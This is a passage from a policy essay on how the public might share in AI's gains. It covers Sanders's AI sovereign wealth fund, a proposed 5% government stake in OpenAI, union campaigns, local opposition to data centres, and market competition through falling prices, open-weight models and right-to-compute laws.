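Altman later suggested a specific figure, a 5% stake from each leading developer. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake in the company*, citing the Financial Times, reports that his model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. Altman had reportedly spoken to President Trump and two members of his cabinet. The talks were still "conceptual" after more than a year, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

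Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that the same 5% stake might instead go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. That would be closer to universal basic capital, because individuals would own the assets.

Trump has also spoken of giving the American public "pieces" of AI companies. Unlike Sanders, he has discussed stakes that companies would agree to. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for Congress published in late August, noted that as of July the White House had released no details of these discussions.

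Some observers doubt that generosity explains OpenAI's offer. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* highlights the timing, but the delay can't have prompted the idea if the talks had already lasted more than a year. The terms are better evidence of motive than the timing, because a company that expects Congress to act eventually would much rather agree to give up 5% than be legally forced to give up 50%.

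### What each person would receive

In the table, each fund is divided equally among 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, and is assumed to pay out 5% of its value a year.

| Fund | Value | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $184 | $9.20 |
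| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion and of Anthropic at $1.5 trillion | $137.5 billion | $404 | $20 |

Sanders's fund would pay about 112 times as much as a 5% stake in OpenAI, because he asks for ten times the percentage of businesses worth about eleven times as much as OpenAI. A year's dividend from the OpenAI stake would not pay for one month's token allowance of $10.

Even Sanders's payment of $1,000 a year would not replace a wage. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) wrongly describes the payment as monthly. Paying $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. At a 5% payout, that would require a fund of about $82 trillion, nearly twelve times the size of his.

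In total, his fund would distribute $350 billion a year, or roughly 1% of US national income. That is far less than in the earlier example, where the labour share fell to 20% and restoring the original distribution required moving 30% of all income. Supporters can answer that if AI companies' profits became ten times as large relative to the economy, the public's half would too, without Congress having to pass another law.

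Revenue from an ordinary profits tax would grow too, but the tax raises nothing from a company that has yet to make a profit, and it is harder to collect from one that moves abroad. Shares also let the public benefit early, as a company's value rises. Tom's Hardware valued a 5% stake in OpenAI at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation. A government that had accepted that stake in March would have gained nearly $20 billion by November.

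However, AI could put many people out of work while competition keeps AI companies' profits low. In the earlier example of the insurer, $54 of the clerk's $60 went to the insurer's shareholders or customers rather than to the model's developer. A fund that held only AI shares would receive none of that $54, but a fund invested in the whole stock market would gain from whatever part the insurer kept. The broader fund would therefore be better insurance against lost wages, though it would give the public less say over AI.

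### Owning what the state regulates

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when its own rules lower the company's value. Axios raised this concern about the proposed OpenAI stake, since the government also weighs whether to limit the release of OpenAI's models. If a safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5% stake would fall by about $6 billion and a 50% stake by about $62 billion. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) also argues that owning shares gives a government a financial incentive to help these companies grow.

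The objection that owning shares gives the government a conflict of interest is weaker than it looks when the stake is small. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so the Treasury already has a larger interest in OpenAI's future profits than a 5% shareholding would give it. But if the government owns shares, everyone can see a loss on the day it happens. If the fund pays dividends, voters also have a conflict of interest. A household of four that relied on $4,120 a year from Sanders's fund might oppose a politician who wanted to halt a dangerous model.

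Owning a stake in one company also creates a temptation to favour it over its rivals. Altman's and Sanders's plans both largely avoid this by including all the leading developers. Sanders's plan would also forbid the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, and require it to publish those votes every quarter. The commission would have no duty to maximise returns, because solvency is only one of its five goals.

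*Reason* makes the opposite complaint, that Sanders would create a whole new regulatory regime for the technology industry. The commissioners would have a great deal of discretion, because worker welfare and fair competition can easily conflict and the bill doesn't rank them.

The commissioners' independence is also less secure than it appears. Sanders says the nominees would come from a bipartisan list, but under the Senate bill, the Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for four seats and the House speaker for the other three. Although at most four commissioners could belong to one party, a party that held the presidency and both chambers could choose which members of the other party got the remaining seats.

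Voluntary stakes might have even fewer safeguards. The Trump administration has already taken shares in more than a dozen companies, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that these include an $8.9 billion investment in the chipmaker Intel. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) compares the holdings with the 2008 bank rescue, for which Congress set up a special inspector general, an oversight panel and regular audits. The current holdings have no equivalent oversight, and even in the bank rescue the inspector general complained that taxpayers weren't being told what the recipients did with the money.

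Non-voting shares would remove most of the government's power over the companies, but it would still have an interest in their profits. Universal basic capital would give the shares to citizens, which would disperse the votes. It therefore has an advantage over a state fund if the main worry is government control, provided that people keep their shares.

### Start-ups and new investment

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that the Sanders bill would slow innovation. Analysts interviewed by The Center Square expected it to handicap US companies and drive them abroad. These criticisms overstate the immediate effect, because an AI company would have the same chips, staff, customers and cash right after the tax as before it, although it would face difficulty when it needed more money.

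Although Sanders calls the tax one-time, a company would have to match every later issue of shares with an equal issue to the Treasury. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, the Treasury owns half, and the company raises $10 billion from new investors. It is now worth $110 billion, so the Treasury's half is worth $55 billion. The new investors will insist on getting shares worth the $10 billion they put in. That leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion, $5 billion less than they had before.

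Few industries depend as heavily on outside money as AI. Deutscher reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and, as of July, had commitments of more than $665 billion for chips and data centres. AI companies could borrow more instead of issuing shares, but heavy debt is risky for a firm without steady profits. The tax would also apply to shares issued to employees, making it more expensive to pay staff in stock.

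The bill includes this rule because a 50% public holding would shrink to about 17% in ten years if a company sold a tenth of itself to new investors every year and the Treasury received nothing. Congress has to choose between protecting the public's share and making it cheap for companies to raise money.

The threshold is a further problem for new companies. Venture investors expect most of their start-ups to fail and count on a few large successes. If a fund invests equal amounts in ten companies, loses everything on nine and gets back 15 times its money on the tenth, it gets back 1.5 times its total investment. If the successful company has to hand over half of its stock on passing $200 million in receipts, the fund gets back only 0.75 times its investment and would have done better not to invest. Established companies would suffer less, in that their investors have already spent the money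 and can't reverse the decision.

Sanders's bill would still treat a company that moved abroad as American if its former shareholders held more than half of it, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. This does little about founders who start their companies in other countries.

A more gradual schedule would answer much of the objection. The public's share could rise from zero at $200 million of receipts to its full level at, say, $10 billion. Altman's 5% would do far less harm to investment in any case but would also raise very little.

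### Dependence on high valuations

Sanders's $7 trillion figure reflects share prices during an investment boom. The Congressional Research Service points out that US share prices were historically high in August, and that the railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom both ended in sharp falls. OpenAI's valuation is 25 times its annualised revenue, according to Deutscher's figures. Investors also disagree about Anthropic's value, which one shareholder reportedly suggested was nearer $1 trillion than $1.5 trillion.

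Sanders replies that if valuations fall, the companies will bear the losses and the government won't. This is true in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, but dividend recipients would lose income. If share prices fell by 60%, the yearly payment would drop from $1,030 to about $410, possibly during a recession in which many of them were also losing their jobs. The tax itself might push share prices down, because investors would pay less for shares in a company that couldn't raise money cheaply.

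A more immediate problem is that the fund may not receive enough cash. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares, and that Sanders expects the money to come from the companies' dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI firms don't yet make a profit. To give the fund $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, since private owners would receive the other half. That is 5% of their market value, while large US companies have recently paid between 1% and 2%. If the companies paid 1%, each American would get about $206 a year. The commission could press for higher dividends, but the companies want to spend that money on data centres.

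The bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, but the ban does not cover the rest of the federal budget. If all citizens depended on these companies, the government would find it hard to let one collapse.

### Lawfulness and prospects

The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional, but doesn't name the grounds. Two seem likely. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and the bill would give existing owners nothing. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes, other than income taxes, among the states by population, and a tax on owning property may count as direct. Sanders calls his tax an excise on AI activity, which would exempt it from that rule, but the amount owed depends on a company's stock, not on how much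 AI business it does.

His supporters can answer that Congress has wide powers to tax and that courts rarely treat a tax as a taking. But this tax would give the government votes and board seats, which makes it look more like a compulsory acquisition without compensation. A levy on AI receipts that companies could settle in cash or shares would be easier to defend, though the public might then end up with no say in how the companies behave.

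Companies that donate their shares have no such complaint if they are free to refuse, but they may not be when the same government decides whether they can release their next model.

Neither plan was close to becoming law. BillTrack50's tracking page, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), listed a single sponsor in August and no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it. Roll Call described its passage as unlikely while Republicans controlled Congress. Sanders pointed to a different obstacle, the AI companies' ability to spend heavily in elections against politicians who oppose them.

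## The case for building a mass movement first

People who want to build a mass movement first would not be surprised that Sanders's bill has stalled. They think the owners of AI, and the governments that depend on them, will share control only when organised people can leave them worse off if they refuse than if they agree, so they think organising has to come before working out the details of tokens, dividends and voting shares.

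A mid-2026 essay in the US magazine The New Republic reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that governments already know how to tax capital, run public funds and widen share ownership, but the people who would gain from these policies lack the cohesion to demand them.

Fear of an organised public may already be influencing the industry. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged billionaires in January 2026 to support higher taxes on AI wealth, warning that they would otherwise get "a bad version designed by a mob". In May, OpenAI's foundation committed $250 million to help workers and communities through the disruption and to test ways of sharing AI's gains. If fear is part of the motive, donors may stop giving once it fades.

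### Why promises made under threat lapse

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) built a model to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote when it would have been cheaper to buy them off for a while.

In the model, a rich minority governs and a poor majority has no vote. In most years the poor can't revolt, but occasionally conditions make it possible. The rich can then pay the poor something, extend the vote or do nothing, and the poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds but destroys part of the economy, so the poor will accept a good enough offer instead.

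Payments alone may not satisfy the poor, who know that the rich have no reason to continue them once the threat of revolt passes. The vote lets the majority set taxes every year, including years when it couldn't revolt.

Suppose the rich can transfer 10 a year, revolt is possible in one year out of ten, and the poor value a payment next year at 90% of the same payment now (a discount factor of 0.9). If the rich pay now, and afterwards only when revolt is possible, the two offers are worth

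promise = 10 + 0.1 × 10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10 + 9 = 19

guaranteed yearly transfer = 10 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 100.

If a revolt is worth 50 to the poor after subtracting the damage it causes, they will reject the promise and accept the guarantee, so only an institution that outlasts the threat will prevent the revolt.

The rich can't solve this by paying more in dangerous years. They would have to pay about 26 each time to make the promise worth 50, but the model limits what they can pay, because owners who face very high taxes move their capital into activities the state can't tax. AI companies that can move abroad create a similar limit.

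The guarantee also has to be fairly secure. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away once it is granted. If the yearly transfer instead had more than an 11% chance of being permanently repealed each year, it would be worth less than 50, and the poor would revolt anyway.

A movement that is always strong may win payments without gaining political power. If q is the chance that revolt is possible in any later year, the promise is worth 10 + 90q, which reaches 50 when q is about 44%. Above that level, the poor can expect payments often enough to accept them, and the rich keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state in the nineteenth century without real democratisation.

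That result changes if the movement expects to lose its strength, as it might if AI made strikes harmless. Suppose people could revolt in each of the next five years and never again. Five payments of 10 are worth only 41 today, so even a movement that is very strong now should insist on an institution. This is probably the best argument for organising early.

If a movement has only a few years in which it can force concessions, it needs to work out in advance which policies to demand. Citizens of today's democracies already have the vote, so they would need to use it to win something further, such as shares with voting rights, seats on company boards or an AI entitlement that is hard to repeal. A movement without a specific demand could easily settle for one year's payment.

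The model also leaves out much of the work of building a movement. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the poor as a single player, arguing that rebels can exclude anyone who stays at home from the spoils. A citizen's dividend wouldn't exclude them. Sanders's fund would pay someone who had never attended a meeting the same $1,030 a year as someone who had organised a hundred, so each person has a reason to leave the organising to others.

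*Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the formal proposition about when elites extend the vote. Osborne also disputes their history in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (2024), arguing that they misinterpreted statements by Earl Grey about Britain's 1832 Reform Act. The arithmetic is valid under its assumptions, but it can't establish that elites actually behaved this way.

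### Union campaigns

Unions have mostly bargained over how employers use AI rather than who owns it. In 2023, Hollywood's writers and actors struck over pay. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* recounts that they were also striking over AI-written scripts and digital copies of performers. About 11,500 writers were on strike for 148 days. Their new contract stopped studios from requiring them to use AI or counting its output as literary material, the category that determines writers' credit and pay. The actors won rules on consent and payment for digital copies.

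The writers' contract bound the studios for three years, but the union would need a credible threat to strike when it expired. In the model's terms, this made the contract something between a promise and a lasting institution.

Unions have sought similar protections in more recent disputes. In November 2026, journalists at Reuters authorised a strike over AI and wages. It would be their first open-ended stoppage since 1980 if their bargaining committee calls it (Culpepper, *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages*, 2026). In Ontario, the public-sector unions OPSEU and CUPE have brought AI clauses into contract talks, though an arbitration ruling there suggests employers are resisting (Canadian HR Reporter, *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table*, 2026).

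Only about one in ten US employees belongs to a union, so contracts like these directly cover few people. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, an Economic Policy Institute brief in a series with the AFL-CIO union federation's Tech Institute, makes the general case that workers need countervailing power as employers deploy AI.

*Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, has a more detailed plan. Employers would have to disclose their use of AI and consult, or even negotiate with, their staff before introducing it. Unions would gain new bargaining rights, and workers would sit on company boards. A levy with automatic enrolment would give each worker a "portable benefits wallet" to spend on union membership, training or legal help.

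The wallet would help people with no fixed workplace, such as freelance translators, who can't easily bargain with an employer. It would also reduce the temptation to leave the organising to others, since everyone would be enrolled from the start. But it would require legislation, so a movement too weak to influence Parliament could not start with it.

### The revolt against data centres

Local opponents of data centres have had more visible success than unions. Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (2026) reports that opponents had formed 833 groups in 49 US states by early 2026, about twice as many as before. *Q1 2026* (2026), by Data Center Watch, a project that tracks this opposition, counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025.

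Opponents blocked or delayed another 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion. These figures can't be reliably added together, because the first two include delayed projects, which may still go ahead. They also don't amount to a halt in data center construction, since OpenAI's spending commitments alone are far larger.

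On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres and approved 27 that restricted or opposed them:

| Type of measure approved | Number |
|---|---|
| Partial ban | 12 |
| Full ban | 5 |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 |
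| Zoning rules | 2 |
| Requirement for voters' approval | 2 |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 |

Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots group, supported restrictions on data centres in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Several Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote. In a university poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

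The opposition has also reached state governments. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban early in the year, and the governors-elect of Maine and Georgia have both called for a pause. New York has started a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centres. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a wider shift towards governments imposing restrictions before developers propose anything.

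These victories suggest that organised people can beat a wealthy industry. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, belongs to a network that spent millions on the midterms. Ruddock judges that the spending achieved little, so Sanders may overestimate what money can do against politicians who oppose AI companies. But Ruddock notes that a single issue rarely decides a statewide or national race, and voters were also angry about prices and corruption. The local measures are clearer evidence because they concerned only data centres.

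However, they are evidence about data centres, not about who should own AI. Trapnell lists voters' worries as electricity, water, land and noise. Some campaigners do connect data centres with how money is distributed. James Talarico, the senator-elect from Texas, wants data centres to lose a state sales-tax exemption that may cost $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans resented officials who closed their schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

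### Why workers have not formed a mass movement

No movement on this scale has formed around ownership of AI. The closest is a union campaign in California, where organisers said in May that they had gathered more than 1.5 million signatures for a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. The tax would pay for health care, education and food assistance, but it wouldn't give anyone a stake in AI.

The New Republic argues that displaced workers should become owners of the capital that replaced them, but acknowledges that they are still scattered and unorganised. One reason it gives is that they lack a shared identity. Steelworkers could organise around a common craft, a workplace and an employer to oppose, while analysts and programmers who lose work to AI often have none of these. One software engineer quoted in the essay had handed his coding over to AI agents and now saw himself as an "AI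 manager", seemingly with some pride. He didn't think he had been displaced, so he had little reason to join a union of displaced programmers.

Employers can also shrink an occupation without firing anyone, by no longer hiring beginners. The people who would have joined it never meet, and the number already in it falls each year. According to the essay, AI is also spreading within months, while unions take years to build.

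A simpler explanation is that AI has not yet put large numbers of people out of work. If so, the lack of a movement is weak evidence about whether displaced workers could form one. The argument about lost identity would face a real test only if unemployment rose sharply and people still failed to organise.

In mid-2025, a member of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, argued in Waging Nonviolence that successful movements tend to have a shared grievance, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and a political system open to change. AI lacked most of these, partly because people enjoyed using it. Data-centre campaigns have since found a grievance and many political openings without a single national leader or a disaster to rally around, so these conditions look helpful rather than necessary.

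The New Republic cites, as a reason for some hope, research at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute which found that an idea spreads to the majority once 10% of people are committed to it. That result came from computer simulations in which everyone outside the committed minority was open to persuasion. AI companies and their investors are committed too, and they can pay for advertising, so organisers can't safely assume that 10% would be enough.

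The magazine also cites Engine No. 1, a small activist fund that won three seats on ExxonMobil's board in 2021 with the backing of large pension funds. Workers could gain some influence over AI companies in the same way through their pensions, but only over companies whose shares the funds can buy, which for now excludes OpenAI.

### Stopping AI or sharing it

A movement strong enough to make AI companies share might decide to stop them instead. Of the 27 measures that voters approved in November, 20 were bans or moratoriums and only one, in Perry, Ohio, was about financial guarantees.

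Sterri and Skjelbred would welcome a movement to stop AI (*Automation and its Discontents*, 2025). They fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity, so they want a lasting international ban on research into it. Other philosophers had suggested using AI accidents to win support for a ban, but Sterri and Skjelbred think companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, while a very large one might come too late. They would use anger over lost jobs instead. Unions could organise across borders, and small businesses threatened by AI might join them.

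This plan requires automation to happen quickly. If it is slow, workers can find new jobs, governments can calm them with small concessions, and people who lose out may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that campaigners might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose policies that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI and universal basic income.

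The two goals conflict directly here. A generous AI dividend would be a victory for supporters of sharing, but by Sterri and Skjelbred's reasoning it could remove the anger needed to win a ban. They have good reason to expect this, because in Acemoglu and Robinson's model the rich make payments to prevent a revolt.

Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their strategy is ethically dubious and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power or increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI. Campaigners would have to divide into one group that sped up automation and another that organised its victims. The plan might fail if the public found out, and publishing it in a journal makes that more likely. Workers who learned that their allies had opposed unemployment support to keep them angry would have good reason to leave the movement.

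The data-centre campaigns also cast doubt on the claim that a coalition against AI is hard to build before jobs are clearly at risk. Hundreds of groups formed while US unemployment was low. But their members have not generally asked for a ban on AI research, and a company that can't build a data centre in Ohio can still train a model in another state.

Stopping AI could limit economic centralisation. If firms still need people to do most work, workers keep their wages and their power to strike. But a ban would not redistribute existing wealth, and it would give up any improvement AI might have brought to living standards. A halt to new data centres alone could make concentration worse, because it would protect the owners of existing ones from competition and let them charge more for compute.

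Communities that can stop a project can also bargain for a share of its profits. How much they can demand depends on how many of them organise together. Suppose a data centre would earn its developer $500 million in one town and $480 million at the next-best site. The town can demand at most $20 million before the developer leaves. If every possible site belongs to the same coalition, the coalition can demand nearly the whole $500 million. The New Republic's distinction between local action and broad political power therefore matters in practice.

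A conditional, temporary halt to data-centre construction would fit this approach. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed one that would last until federal safeguards exist, and Sanders could add public ownership to the conditions. He would then have to keep the support of both people who object to the noise, which a dividend would not reduce, and people who want the dividend, which depends on the data centres opening.

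Any such bargain also faces the commitment problem. A town can refuse a permit only before construction, so a developer that has promised jobs and tax revenue has less reason to deliver them afterwards. Perry's measure deals with this by requiring hyperscale developers that seek certain tax incentives to provide financial guarantees to the community.

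## The case for relying on markets and competition

Defenders of markets think people can gain from AI without having to threaten its owners. A company that overcharges loses customers to its rivals even if nobody has organised against it, and that pressure continues after a strike ends.

Supporters of relying on markets argue that competition is already spreading AI. It reaches more than a billion people, many of whom pay nothing, and the price of any given capability falls quickly. Rival developers and open-weight models limit what any one company can charge. They say a government that handed out AI would centralise control over it, because the government would have to decide who supplies it, how much each person gets and on what terms.

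There is good evidence that many people use AI for free. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and Lehane has said that most people who use its products are on free tiers. As of July, free users of its coding agent also had access to GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of its three newest models, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026).

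### Falling prices

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked the cost of running AI models on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the best-value models, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. They measured the cost of whole tests rather than the price per token because newer models often reason at length and so can use more tokens per task, even as each token gets cheaper.

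At that rate, a task that costs $10 today will cost $1 to $2 in a year and 10 to 40 cents in two. Congress could easily take two years to pass something like Frazier's token floor, and by then Maria might be able to pay for the same help herself.

A price war broke out in 2026. In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80% (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). In September, xAI released a model that it marketed on value for money. According to Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, other companies' new releases eliminated much of the model's price advantage within 24 hours.

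Better technology probably explains most of the longer decline in prices. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold decline each year to more efficient algorithms, and smaller effects to cheaper chips and competition. But competition also affects whether customers or shareholders get the savings. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI, which cut Luna's price by 80% and at first left the price of its most powerful model unchanged. This is consistent with rivals being strongest in the market for cheaper models.

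The same study found, however, that the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. Supporters of markets reply that customers seldom have to wait long for a similar model at a lower price. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. On 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found comparable, at $2 and $10.

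Test scores may also make cheap models look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that developers often make small models by training them on the outputs of larger ones, and that these models do disproportionately well on benchmarks but seem more brittle. It still considers a five- to tenfold annual fall very fast.

### Open-weight rivals

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it or raise its price, so the model limits a leading company's power. How much it does so depends on how far the model lags behind that company's best model.

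In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a gap of 8–10 months on tests with private questions and 4–6 months on tests with public ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can't train their models on the questions. For hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in October.

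Suppose a year's use of the best closed model is worth $1 million to a bank, while an open-weight model from a few months earlier is worth $900,000 and costs $100,000 to run. The bank gains $800,000 from the open model, so it will pay at most $200,000 for the closed one. But if the bank uses AI to trade against rivals that have the latest model, the older one might be worth only $300,000 to it. The closed model's developer could then charge up to $800,000. Open-weight models therefore protect users well from high prices when an older model is nearly as good for the task, such as explaining a lease, but poorly when users need the latest model to beat their rivals.

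On a service that routes requests from business software to AI models, open-weight models handled 29% of tokens in June 2026, up from 11% in April, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). They accounted for less than 4% of spending and closed models for the rest, so open-weight tokens cost on average about a tenth as much as closed-model tokens.

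Open-weight models also need hardware to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, while a top gaming graphics card from 2025 has 32 gigabytes. Most people who use such a model will rent it from a company with a data centre.

Supporters of markets have two replies. The first is that smaller models catch up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year. The second is that many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so dissatisfied customers can switch. Switching works less well than it might, because *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that price did not reliably predict the quality of a provider's answers, and that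 quality sometimes fell without warning. A software company can test its providers every week, but Maria would need someone to do it for her.

### Zuckerberg's auction

Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known recent case for spreading AI through the market in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that safety comes from a balance of power. In his example, someone who alone had a superintelligent AI lawyer could win cases she deserved to lose, but courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one.

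Meta would offer free versions to billions of people, and those who wanted more compute would bid for it in an auction. Zuckerberg says this would give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". The essay doesn't explain how the auction would work, but a common auction design shows why the idea is attractive.

Suppose Meta can run three large jobs in a given hour, and four customers bid $9, $5, $4 and $2. The top three win, and each pays the highest losing bid, $2. In an hour with only three bidders, the price drops to zero, or to Meta's minimum if it sets one. Maria could have her accounts done cheaply at three in the morning, on chips that might otherwise sit idle.

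An auction doesn't stop the seller from restricting supply, however. If Meta ran only two jobs, the price would rise to $4 and its revenue from $6 to $8. Only a rival with spare chips could prevent this, by serving the customer Meta turned away. The promise of the lowest possible price therefore depends on competition between suppliers, which an auction run by one of them can't provide.

Bids also reflect what people can afford, which is why Frazier objects that Maria's landlord could outbid her. For the same reason, Daly disputes that an auction finds what people collectively value. An economist would reply that the problem is how money is distributed, and that the government can give Maria cash without interfering in the auction. This is a good reply to people who want to redesign the auction, but an economist who makes it accepts that redistribution is needed.

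The free tier would protect her only as much as Meta chose. Zuckerberg doesn't say how much capacity he would reserve for it, and Meta can't sell compute that it gives away. PPC Land points out that he compares a world where one person has superintelligence with one where everyone does, and leaves out the case where everyone has some but a few have far more.

### "Right to compute" laws

Zuckerberg told Axios that centralisation worried him more than the specific risks others raise, and in his essay he warns against restrictions that would concentrate AI in a few institutions. State legislators with similar fears have tried to pass laws limiting government.

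Montana enacted a Right to Compute Act in April 2025. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), government restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". US courts apply a similar test to laws that burden fundamental rights, while ordinary business regulation usually needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim. ALEC, which drafts model bills for state legislatures and promotes one on this subject, says the burden of proof moves from the citizen to the government.

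To ban downloads of an open-weight model, a Montana agency would have to show that the danger was serious and that no narrower rule would deal with it. The legislature based this protection on the state constitution's rights to property and free expression, according to Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025). The Act still leaves room for regulation, and its title, as listed in Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), includes a requirement for shutdowns of critical infrastructure controlled by AI.

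This is a negative right. It does not provide anyone with a computer, AI tokens or an internet connection, and the rule on restrictions binds only the government. If OpenAI closes a Montanan's account, she has no claim under it. A state law also cannot stop Congress from restricting AI.

The right may be worth most to whoever owns the most compute. According to the James Madison Institute, which supports the Act, the right covers organisations as well as individuals, so a developer might use it to challenge a county's ban on data centres or a state rule making large owners share their capacity. Supporters could answer that big companies can already afford lobbyists and lawyers, while a hobbyist needs the law to protect her from the start.

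New Hampshire considered a similar act in 2026, but Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as sent for further study and not enacted. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that the state's House had already rejected a constitutional version in January.

### Competition policy

Many people who want decentralised AI also worry about private power, which limits on government don't restrain. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) supports Zuckerberg's aim of open, decentralised AI but calls him the last person to trust with it. For someone who holds both views, the natural remedy is competition policy, which tries to keep markets open without taxing anyone or giving anyone shares.

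Antitrust law lets the government block mergers and stop dominant companies from shutting out rivals. A regulator could, for example, require a cloud company to rent chips to developers whose models compete with its own. Data portability rules would write Lehane's element of choice into law by letting people take their data when they switch suppliers. Interoperability rules would require products from different companies to work together, so that Maria's agent could place an order with a wholesaler that uses another company's software.

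Woolf describes programmers switching models with a toggle in their coding tools, and thinks this is one reason prices fell so sharply. It would be much harder to leave the kind of personal agent Zuckerberg wants, which would understand its user's goals and everything she cares about.

Suppose Maria pays $20 a month for a service that a rival offers for $12. If moving two years of accounts and correspondence costs her $200 in lost time, she needs 25 months to recover it and will probably stay. If portability rules cut that cost to $16, she recovers it in two months. Her current supplier knows this, so it has to lower its price even if she never moves.

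These rules cost little compared with a token programme and avoid the conflict of interest that comes with government shareholding. But portability can give thieves, as well as rivals, access to records, and companies can't freely improve an interface that a regulator has specified.

### Chips and data centres

Competition is weakest in the supply of compute. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, according to *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026). Goodman argues that giving everyone access to AI won't empower them if a few companies monopolise the compute. A developer of open-weight models that competes with Google may still have to rent Google's chips.

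New rivals also face rising costs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year, or about 43-fold over three years. Chip performance per dollar has grown by only 49% a year.

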